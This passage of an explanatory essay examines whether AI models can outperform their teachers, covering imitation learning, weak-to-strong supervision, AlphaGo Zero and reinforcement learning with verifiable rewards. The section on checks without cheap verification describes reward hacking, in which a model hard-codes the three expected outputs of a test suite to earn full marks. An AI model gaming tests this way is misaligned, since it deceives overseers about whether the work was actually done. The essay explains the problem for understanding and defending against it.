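| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The gain from voting shrinks to zero at f = 0.5, and beyond that voting does harm. More data doesn't help with the misleading positions, because adding experts of the same kind would only make the model more confident in the wrong move.

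### Chess players rated below 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess games from the website Lichess, whose database for January to October 2023 holds about a billion. They trained three small models on games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to predict the written record of a game, symbol by symbol. They received the moves and the result, but not the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

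Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them, so the 1000 model greatly improved on its best teachers. At a temperature of 1 the improvement disappeared, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed 1500 at any temperature.

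Most of the benefit came from relatively few positions. Across 100 games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. We would expect this if weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, and the vote removes most of these blunders.

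Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model didn't improve because a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors, whereas a player rated 1000 does resemble an erratic 1500. In positions common enough to compare, the games of the stronger groups did show less variety. But the comparison leaves out most middlegame positions, because they occur only once in the data. Another possible explanation is that 1500 may be about as well as a small model can play without seeing the board, since the two models that improved also stopped near that rating. A larger model trained on the same games could help to separate the two explanations.

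The ratings are also indirect. Zhang and colleagues rated Stockfish from games against programs that imitate people, and then rated their own models from games against Stockfish.

An obvious objection is that this is only averaging, and that "transcendence" overstates it. Zhang and colleagues largely agree, writing that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not devise. The result does refute the claim that a copying student can't beat its best teacher at all. But in the paper's ideal setting, the most probable answer is always one that some teacher might have given, so the student can beat every teacher overall without ever giving an answer that was beyond all of them.

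### Specialists who write about what they know

So far we have assumed that each expert is equally likely to answer any question. In reality, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to distinguish three ways a student that copies its teachers can outperform them. Skill denoising removes the teachers' separate errors, as in the chess experiment. Skill selection relies on whichever teacher knows the subject. Skill generalisation combines what several teachers know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

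Selection can let a model outscore its teachers even with plain sampling. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 70%. If both write equally about both subjects, a model that samples from their combined text also scores 70%, as the proof requires. But if nine-tenths of the text on each subject comes from the person who knows it, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86%. If those shares are reversed, the model scores 54%, worse than either person.

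Abreu and colleagues proved a general condition for two experts, a and b. A model that learns their mixture can outscore both only if

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r is an expert's expected score on question x, g is the probability that the text on x came from that expert, and E is the average over questions. In words, the expert who is better on a question must tend to write more about it.

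To test all this, they made up a world of people, places and other things, connected by facts such as who was born where. These facts formed a network, called a knowledge graph, whose structure came from Wikidata, a public database. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about this world. Because every name was invented, the models couldn't have learned the answers during pretraining.

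In the denoising experiment, each expert believed a fixed share of the true facts and had random false beliefs in place of the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing still answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, where it gives its most probable answer. For a typical question, the right answer was the most common one, because about 20 experts agreed on it while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

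In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave the experts different specialities. Even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, a model that learned from enough experts became almost perfectly accurate. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to what they knew. However, the experiments covered only experts who kept fairly strictly to what they knew, and real writers don't do this on some subjects.

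Cunningham argues that a language model tends to answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, but also questions about astrology like an astrologer. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 for the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as fact. He expects similar trouble with conspiracy theories and partisan politics, where the people who write the most may be the least informed. Because the model learns from what people choose to write, it can do worse than the average person on such subjects.

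### Questions that none of the teachers could answer

Selection works only when at least one teacher knows the answer. But Cunningham gives a small mathematical example in which a student of two people can answer a question that neither of them can.

Farmer A's wheat yielded 8 tonnes with both fertiliser and irrigation, and 4 with irrigation alone. Farmer B's also yielded 8 tonnes with both, but 6 with fertiliser alone. So A knows that fertiliser adds 4 tonnes, and B knows that irrigation adds 2. Because each knows only one of these effects, neither farmer can work out the yield without fertiliser or irrigation. A student who learns from both sets of records can calculate that it is 8 − 4 − 2 = 2 tonnes.

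In Cunningham's version, a question is a list of features, each +1 or −1, and the answer is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights. If the opening 1 stands for the field itself, followed by fertiliser and irrigation, then the field with neither is

(1, −1, −1) = (1, −1, 1) + (1, 1, −1) − (1, 1, 1)

and its yield is 4 + 6 − 8 = 2. Denoising and selection can only choose among answers that the teachers might have given. Here the student gives one that neither teacher had grounds for, so it could reach even Cunningham's super-strong grade.

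The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the effects of fertiliser and irrigation are additive. If fertiliser does little without water, the student's answer is wrong, and the student cannot tell this from the records. The second is that the farmers record only what they saw. If B guesses that an irrigated field without fertiliser would yield 1 tonne and records the guess, a student that averages the entries will predict 2.5 tonnes, although A measured 4.

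Abreu and colleagues tested whether trained models combine facts from different experts. For example, one expert might know which town a person was born in, while another knows who the mayor of that town is. The test questions were equivalent to asking for the mayor of the person's birthplace, which neither expert knows. The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, learned the separate facts almost perfectly. It also trained on 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge.

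The model then answered 34% of the cross-expert questions correctly. Statistical shortcuts, such as guessing the most frequently named mayor, would have scored about 20%. Rewording the original facts in several ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, here the name of the town, raised it to over 60%. Once the model has written the town's name, some expert could answer the remaining question, so the problem becomes one of selection.

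These results suggest that combining facts is possible but unreliable, at least in a small model. Writing out the steps helped, which matters because current systems routinely do that before answering. But the facts in the test combine by a simple rule, and the model had thousands of examples of it. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills.

Evidence from ordinary language models is suggestive at best. Cunningham said in 2023 that he couldn't find a clear question that a language model could answer and no human could. One of his candidates was GPT-3's ability to answer questions in Catalan fairly well. Its training text included only 35 million words of Catalan, so its answers probably drew on text in other languages, but bilingual people do this too. A stronger case would be translation between two languages when no living person speaks both,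 but he knew of no explicit test.

### Whether a student could find the law in Brahe's journal

A student may also see a pattern in its teachers' records that they missed, because it starts with different assumptions about which patterns are likely. Cunningham calls this having better priors. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that simple linear formulas make better clinical judgements than experts when they have only a few pieces of information to weigh. Cunningham didn't know of a clear case in which a language model beat people because it had better priors. He also lists tacit knowledge as a way a student can exceed its teachers, but it mainly matters for models that learn from people's judgements.

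The thought experiment about Tycho Brahe's journal is such a case, but the model's answer depends on how we question it. Cunningham points out that "Where will Venus be on 16 June?" calls for the answer an astronomer of the time would give, whereas an unfinished journal entry for 16 June calls for the position the astronomer saw. A model that had found the true pattern should answer the two differently.

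A student predicting Brahe's journal could guess tomorrow's position of Mars by continuing the curve of the last few nights. Predicting years ahead, including the months when Mars appears to move backwards, requires knowing something about the orbits of both Mars and the Earth. It is enough to know, as Kepler found, that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus and moves faster when it is nearer the sun. Newton's law of gravity explains why the orbits have that shape, but a student that already has the ellipses would gain very little accuracy from it. Once the student's predictions are as accurate as Brahe's instruments, it can learn little more from the journal.

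In one such experiment, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated planets in ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly, even for solar systems it hadn't encountered. Its R² score was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

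Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They trained it further on a small sample of correct forces on planets. If its predictions of orbits had relied on the law, it should have learned to predict forces easily, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found the correct law when they applied it to a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

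A similar result appeared in the board game Othello. Models that predicted legal moves well often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training on next-move prediction had taught them only as much about the board as the task required.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, like a word. The model therefore began training with no information that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001, and it never fully learned this. A model can't calculate forces from distances if it represents positions inaccurately.

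Liu and colleagues gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Its small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, much like the car drifting off the road. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the model had practice recovering from errors.

Which law the improved model found depended on how much of the past it could use. With 100 earlier positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it was the other way round, and the force came out almost exactly (0.999). Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they fix both where the planet is and how fast it is moving. For a short interval Δt and a sun of mass M,

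r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and G is the gravitational constant.

The model with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. So training for accurate prediction did not favor Newton's laws over Kepler's. Liu and colleagues got a Newtonian model by giving it only two positions, a limit they chose because they already knew the form of the law. They also found the force inside the network by looking for it. The model never output a law, and they acknowledge that a system meant to discover unknown laws would need another way to extract them.

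These experiments support the modest version of the thought experiment, in which a student trained only to predict records learns regularities like Kepler's and uses them to predict better than Brahe could. The experiments count against the more ambitious hope that accurate prediction by itself leads to the deepest explanation. Both studies used large numbers of simulated orbits, whereas Brahe recorded one solar system with the naked eye, so neither settles whether a student could achieve even the modest version from a real journal.

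### Strong students of weak supervisors

The ceiling argument also assumes that the student starts with no knowledge. A language model that has been trained on an enormous amount of text may have learned more about a task than the person labeling its examples knows. In that case, the labels only need to indicate which task to do.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI, because they expected that people would one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Since no such systems were available, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with mistakes. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which showed how well it could do with a perfect supervisor.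 Their main measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (student with correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student it trains 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the supervisor's student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would also be right 60% of the time, and so would recover none of the gap.

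The students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, when the supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. With the weakest supervisors it recovered about a quarter, which Burns and colleagues raised to nearly 80% by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels.

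Students did less well on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors and over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as capable as they were. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Of the three tasks, that one is closest to how developers use human judgements in practice, so the poor result is a reason for caution about the other results.

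The experiment shows that a student can surpass its last supervisor, as GPT-4 surpassed the small model that labelled its examples. It doesn't show that GPT-4 surpassed all its teachers, because GPT-4 had learned most of what it knew from human writing, and people knew the right answers to every task.

Later work explains how a student can avoid copying its supervisor's mistakes, and Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that this can happen in a small neural network. Suppose a weak model can recognise a dog by its face but not by its tail. It labels photographs that show both correctly because it recognises the face. A stronger student trained on those labels can learn that tails go with dogs too, and can then recognise a dog from behind, where its supervisor could only guess.

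Oh and colleagues found that when data was plentiful, the student became nearly perfect early in training, while it still disagreed with some of the supervisor's wrong labels. When training continued until the student matched every label, its accuracy fell back to about the supervisor's level. In this case the ceiling argument was right about a perfect copy, but the student could do better if training stopped early.

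*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves, for a simple class of learners, that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher. Suppose the truth is a straight line and the student can only learn straight lines. One supervisor's answers are alternately 2 too high and 2 too low, and another's are always 1 too high. The first supervisor has the larger error, but a straight line can't follow the zigzag, so the student's line passes through the middle and is almost exactly right. The second supervisor's student copies the error and is always 1 too high. In one case from the paper, supervisors with the same average squared error, 5, produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending only on whether the student can copy their main mistake.

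Even unlimited unlabelled data is provably not always enough to determine which supervisor to trust, because two situations can look identical without correct labels and yet require opposite choices. A limited number of correct labels is enough to decide, but someone has to supply them.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use correct labels to train a small network that estimates, from a weak teacher's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's answers is right. They then train the student only on the answers the network rates most likely to be right. On general-knowledge questions, their smallest teacher was right 53% of the time, but 98% of the answers that passed the filter were correct. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 87.1% after training on those answers and 87.0% after training on correct labels.

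Training on the unfiltered labels had already raised that student's score from 79.4% to 86.0%. By the formula of Burns and colleagues, the student would have recovered 78% of the gap before this training began. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore count only the improvement over the student's starting score, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with the older ones. By their measure, unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement and filtered labels essentially all of it.

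The results in mathematics are more relevant to supervising a system on work its supervisor can't do. A teacher that solved about 4% of problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition, helped a larger student improve from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% when the student learned from correct answers. The filter had learned which answers to trust by training on easier problems with known solutions. It worked much less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. In these experiments, people could check whether the filter was reliable on the harder problems because they had the answers. For problems that no person can solve, developers would have to train such a filter on problems that people can solve and hope that it remains reliable on the harder ones.

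## Whether a learner can exceed its teachers by learning from results

A student that copies its teachers can outperform them by combining what they know, but only if they wrote down the pieces. A student that learns from the results of its own attempts doesn't depend on them in this way. The argument that such a student can exceed its teachers has three premises:

1. It is possible to check whether an attempt succeeded without asking an expert.
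2. The student sometimes succeeds.
3. Rewarding its successes makes them more frequent, both on the problems it practised and on new problems of the same kind.

If all three premises hold for some kind of work, the student can keep improving after it passes everyone who taught it, because the check works just as well on successes no person has had. The argument doesn't show how far the student will improve, and each premise is false for some kinds of work.

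### Go, with human games and without them

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The rules determine who has won, but there are far too many possible games for a computer to search them all.

The AI company DeepMind began its Go program, AlphaGo, by training a neural network to imitate human experts. After training on millions of their moves, the network could predict quite well which move an expert would play. The network then played against versions of itself, with wins as the reward. A second network learned to estimate which side would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead through possible continuations, using the first network to choose which moves to explore and the second to evaluate the resulting positions.

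Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0. No program had beaten a professional at the full-sized game before. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, according to Scientific American. Lee won one of his five games against it.

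These matches couldn't show how much AlphaGo owed to the human games it started from. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. It started with the rules and a network whose parameters were random, and repeated the following steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, guided by the network, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
2. After the game, training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the side that won.
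3. The improved network guides the next search, which therefore finds better moves still.

The network is still copying a teacher, but the teacher is the same network given more computation for each move. The ceiling argument doesn't apply, because the teacher improves whenever the student does. Game results correct mistakes the two share, because a move that both rate highly but that leads to losses will gradually receive a lower estimate.

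Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that, after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. After 40 days it also beat the stronger version that had defeated Ke. It was therefore better than the best professionals at winning games of Go. The computer scientist Satinder Singh took the result as a sign that reinforcement learning can do much better than reliance on human expertise (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017). The result shows that human games were unnecessary for reaching this level, but their absence may not explain the whole margin, because AlphaGo Zero also used one network where its predecessor used several.

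A later program, AlphaZero, used almost the same method to master chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It needed a separately trained network for each game, so its skill at one game did not carry over to the others.

Go is unusually well suited to learning from results. Every game has a winner, so a program playing against itself has successes to learn from even when it plays at random, and its opponent is always at its own level. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had the same advantage. A language model trying to prove a theorem doesn't, because its attempts can all fail, leaving it no successes to learn from.

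### Rewards that a program can compute

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. These are usually mathematics problems, where the program compares the final answer with the correct one, or programming problems, where it runs the model's code on a set of tests.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 showed that large-scale RLVR could greatly improve a model's reasoning, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format. Training didn't score the reasoning itself, so the model could reach the answer in any way that worked. As training went on, it began to check its own work and reconsider earlier steps.

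A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training procedure then gives attempt i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

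Checking an answer against an answer key doesn't require an expert, but someone had to work out the correct answers first. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that human influence remains in the answer attached to each problem. To surpass the people who wrote the answers, a model has to apply what it learned to problems they couldn't solve, which is the second half of the third premise. Proof checkers are an exception because they can verify a proof without an answer key.

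### Work that people can recognise but not produce

Developers can instead base rewards on people's judgements. People typically compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

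RLHF doesn't meet the first premise, because the check is a person's opinion. But it lets a student learn from teachers who can recognise good work even if they couldn't produce it. Cunningham attributes this difference to tacit knowledge, which people use when making judgements but can't consciously access. Similarly, people are much better at recognising a word they saw earlier than at recalling it.

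Suppose an editor can reliably tell which of two opening paragraphs is better, but has a mistaken theory of what makes openings good. When she writes one herself, she follows that theory. A model that has learned to predict her judgements can try thousands of openings and keep the one she would rate highest, which may be better than any she could write.

There is some evidence that a learner can exceed its teachers this way. Cunningham cites a study in which a model trained on human ratings of summaries, and people then preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the comparison may be unfair, because the raters had explicit criteria and it wasn't clear that anyone had given the human writers a reason to meet them. The result supports the claim that the model summarised better than those writers, as judged by those raters, which is weaker than the claim that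 it writes better summaries than people can.

The method can improve a student only as far as the judges can recognise improvement. The participants in the persuasion experiments mostly missed false claims, so they would have been poor judges of an adviser's honesty. Yang and colleagues note that when work is nearly as hard as experts can handle, or harder, the people evaluating it may need a model's help to find the errors.

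### Work without a cheap check

Yang and colleagues say that creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated tasks involving many actions can't be checked exactly. Several results may be acceptable, and the best one may depend on the context, on what someone wants, or on consequences that appear much later. Other work can be checked reliably but slowly. An experiment can show whether a drug helps patients, but it may take years and can't be repeated a million times. Checking whether a research question was worth asking is harder still.

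One substitute is to have a language model judge the answers, perhaps using criteria that people wrote. Another is to reward whichever answer a model gives most often. This has the same weakness as taking a vote among teachers, because training reinforces any mistake that most of the attempts share.

Even a fairly accurate check can mislead a student that rarely succeeds. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a tenth of the model's attempts are correct, about 69% of those that pass are correct:

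0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.69

If only one attempt in a hundred is correct, the share of rewarded attempts that are correct falls to 17%. Harder work therefore requires a more accurate check.

This calculation assumes that wrong answers pass by chance. The problem is worse when a model can pass reliably by using a trick, which is called reward hacking. If a test suite tries a program on only three inputs, a model can get full marks by writing a program that stores the three expected outputs. The trick may be rare at first, but training reinforces it just as it would a real solution, which may be much harder to repeat.

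Developers can make a check harder to cheat. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model that repairs software earns a reward only if its change can be applied, the failing tests now pass, and the tests that passed before still do. But the researchers warn that passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a repair is correct or secure.

Mathematics has a similar problem when the reward depends only on the final answer, because a model can reach the right number by a wrong argument. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that models rarely solved. A model trained with RLVR had produced at least one valid argument on 23 of 25 school-level problems and on four of six problems from the harder AIME competition. These samples are small, but they suggest that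 a correct answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning on harder problems.

### When every attempt fails

The second premise can fail if success is too rare. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.001, 64 attempts produce at least one success only about 6% of the time.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 8 attempts | In 64 | In 1,024 |
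|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 9.7% |

GRPO gives every attempt in a group an advantage of zero if they all fail or all succeed, so the model learns only from problems with mixed results. It can't learn from problems where every attempt fails, which are often the ones that would teach it the most new skills.

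Liang and colleagues measured how often all of a model's attempts at a software repair get the same result and so have no effect on training. One model inserted bugs into working programs, and a student model tried four times to fix each. All four attempts failed in 47 of 63 groups and all four succeeded in three, so nearly 80% of the groups had no effect. Self-play in Go always produces a winner, but this kind of self-play doesn't guarantee a mix of successes and failures.

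An obvious remedy is to show the student a few successes from another source. Liang and colleagues had the student imitate a teacher model's successful repairs of bugs that the student had never managed to fix. They then used reinforcement learning to train the student on bugs it could now fix some of the time.

A student model can improve with help from a teacher that is no better overall. In one experiment, the teacher solved 192 of 688 real repair tasks and the student solved 195. After training, the student solved 208, including 25 that neither model had solved before. The teacher helped because it was good at different things. But the student improved by only about two percentage points, and its score on the full benchmark varied by about one point when the researchers repeated the evaluation. The original student might also have solved some of those 25 tasks with another try.

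Another remedy is to tell the model what it is missing. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 hard mathematics problems that a model had never solved and extracted a "reasoning blueprint" from each, describing the abilities its solution requires. After an intervention based on these blueprints, the model solved 78 of the 98 at least once. This shows that a success rate of zero needn't mean a problem is far beyond the model's ability. But the method only works for problems that someone has already solved.

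*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a training method that uses no human answers. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote short programs and predicted what each would print. An interpreter, a program that runs code, supplied the actual output. The model then trained on the correct outputs for programs it had got wrong at least once in four tries, including those it had never got right. After three rounds, its accuracy on a new exam had risen from 8.3% to 16.7%.

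The same procedure brought no improvement on larger programming tasks or with a bigger model. It also requires a check that can supply the right answer, which rules out proof checkers, because they can reject a failed proof but can't write a correct one.

### New ability or more reliable ability

The main dispute about the third premise is whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Researchers study this with pass@k, the measure in the table above, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, the average pass@k over many problems shows what share of them the model can solve at all, called its coverage.

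Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems before RLVR than after it. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

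A model can become more accurate and lose coverage at the same time. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Training then raises the first figure to 90%, but the model stops producing the unusual approach that the second problem needs.

| Average over both problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| pass@8 | 55% | 50% |
| pass@256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

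Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model, the model before RLVR, limits what RLVR can achieve. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's written solutions, though this test covered only two problems. By contrast, training a small model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning increased the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RLVR training could get past the limit.

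Even if they are right, RLVR might still be able to take a student beyond its teachers. They compared trained models with base models, not with people. A base model has learned from a vast number of writers, and some of its rare successes might be things that none of those writers could do.

The difference between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an old one is also partly a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that typing tokens at random would eventually solve any problem, but reply that base models succeed within about a thousand attempts, which is a practical number. But reliability matters more as work gets longer, and becoming more reliable at steps a model can already do can let it finish tasks that were, for most purposes, beyond it. If a proof has ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a thousand attempts.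 If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it completes the proof about 60% of the time.

Later experiments with ordinary RLVR mostly support the findings of Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a model answered correctly only after training. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve, so the developers cancelled a longer run.

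But RLVR may do more than merely sharpen the base model's preferences. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with RLVR. They had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it raised accuracy to 18.4%, about 90% of the full gain. Beginning each solution with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone produced about a third of the gain.

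Making the base model favour its own most probable solutions did not consistently improve its results on these problems. So the trained model had learned to make choices that the base model usually wouldn't, and those choices changed everything written afterwards. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. It may therefore be possible to keep much of the accuracy that RLVR adds without losing the variety it removes.

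Those who think that RLVR can add new ability argue that the ordinary version gives the model no opportunity to gain it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that every attempt fails on the examples that most require new kinds of reasoning. It proposes a curriculum in which the model works up to problems that it couldn't solve at first. Other developers train for much longer on a wider range of tasks and claim larger gains in coverage. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that its experiment didn't test this approach.

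*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) may explain why some researchers find growth in coverage and others find shrinkage. The team first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some common in its training data and others rare, and then used reinforcement learning. Practice on common digits reduced the network's coverage. Practice on rare digits increased it at first, but coverage then fell because the network forgot the common ones. Networks trained from scratch with reinforcement learning lost no coverage.

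Nguyen and colleagues found that training language models on hard problems added little to average accuracy but did the most to expand the range of problems the models could solve. They suggest that this expansion is visible on unfamiliar tasks, where a model has little to forget, but is hidden by forgetting in ordinary mathematics and programming, which the base model already knows well.

The results in *Flat-RLVR* (2026) fit this explanation. After ordinary GRPO training, a model lost the ability to solve 6.3% of problems and gained the ability to solve 5.4%, so its coverage barely changed even though the set of problems it could solve changed a good deal. With a variant that favours parameter settings where small changes do little harm to performance, the model lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%. Some of these gains and losses will be due to chance, because a model may solve a difficult problem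 in one set of attempts and not in the next, but chance doesn't easily explain why losses exceeded gains with ordinary GRPO and gains exceeded losses with the variant.

The first half of the third premise therefore has strong support, since rewarding successes reliably makes them more frequent. The claim that this carries over to new problems of the same kind also has strong support, because accuracy improves on benchmarks that the models didn't practise on. The evidence that RLVR makes previously unsolvable problems solvable is weaker, and the results depend on how developers choose the problems and prevent forgetting. Much of this evidence also comes from fairly small models (the largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters), and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

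### Better data than experts can supply

A student that has caught up with human experts needs better training material than theirs to keep improving. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson considers whether this would halt progress once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. He uses the term human-quality ceiling, a concept he admits is vague, for roughly the best data that developers can easily obtain from experts or from things people have made. A good undergraduate's worked solution falls below the ceiling, and a demonstration by a future superintelligence would be above it.

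Developers have so far improved their training data by bringing it closer to the level of the best human work. They filter out poor text and pay specialists for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Other companies turn existing software into exercises in which a model has to reproduce what human programmers built. All these methods draw on skills people already have or work they have already finished.

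An AI system that has learned all it can from existing demonstrations would have to create better ones, perhaps by thinking about each for a long time and then training on the results, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches. It would need exercises that teach it to write better software than anyone has written, rather than exercises based on existing software. Davidson expects this to take more work and computing power.

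He doesn't expect it to be impossible, because setting a problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers and ask a model to recover them from the product. They can check the answer instantly without knowing how to factor the product themselves. Davidson says that human experts already build training exercises that produce data above the ceiling.

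Davidson therefore expects progress to slow when AI systems pass the ceiling, but not to stop. Suppose that without this difficulty, three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and about 5.3 months. If creating data from scratch makes each step take 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months, so each step would still be faster than the one before. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time, even counting a separate slowdown he expects because people will have written nothing about the techniques that AI systems invent. He adds that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

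This reasoning depends on the handicap staying about the same. If it grew by half at each step, the three improvements would take 18 months each, and progress wouldn't accelerate. That could happen if better work is also harder to check. A proof checker handles a proof by a superhuman mathematician as easily as one by a student, provided somebody writes it in the checker's language. But a research plan or an explanation would have to be judged either by a person who can no longer follow the work well, or by another AI system, in which case the reward would be only as good as that system's judgement.

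## Whether AI systems surpass human researchers

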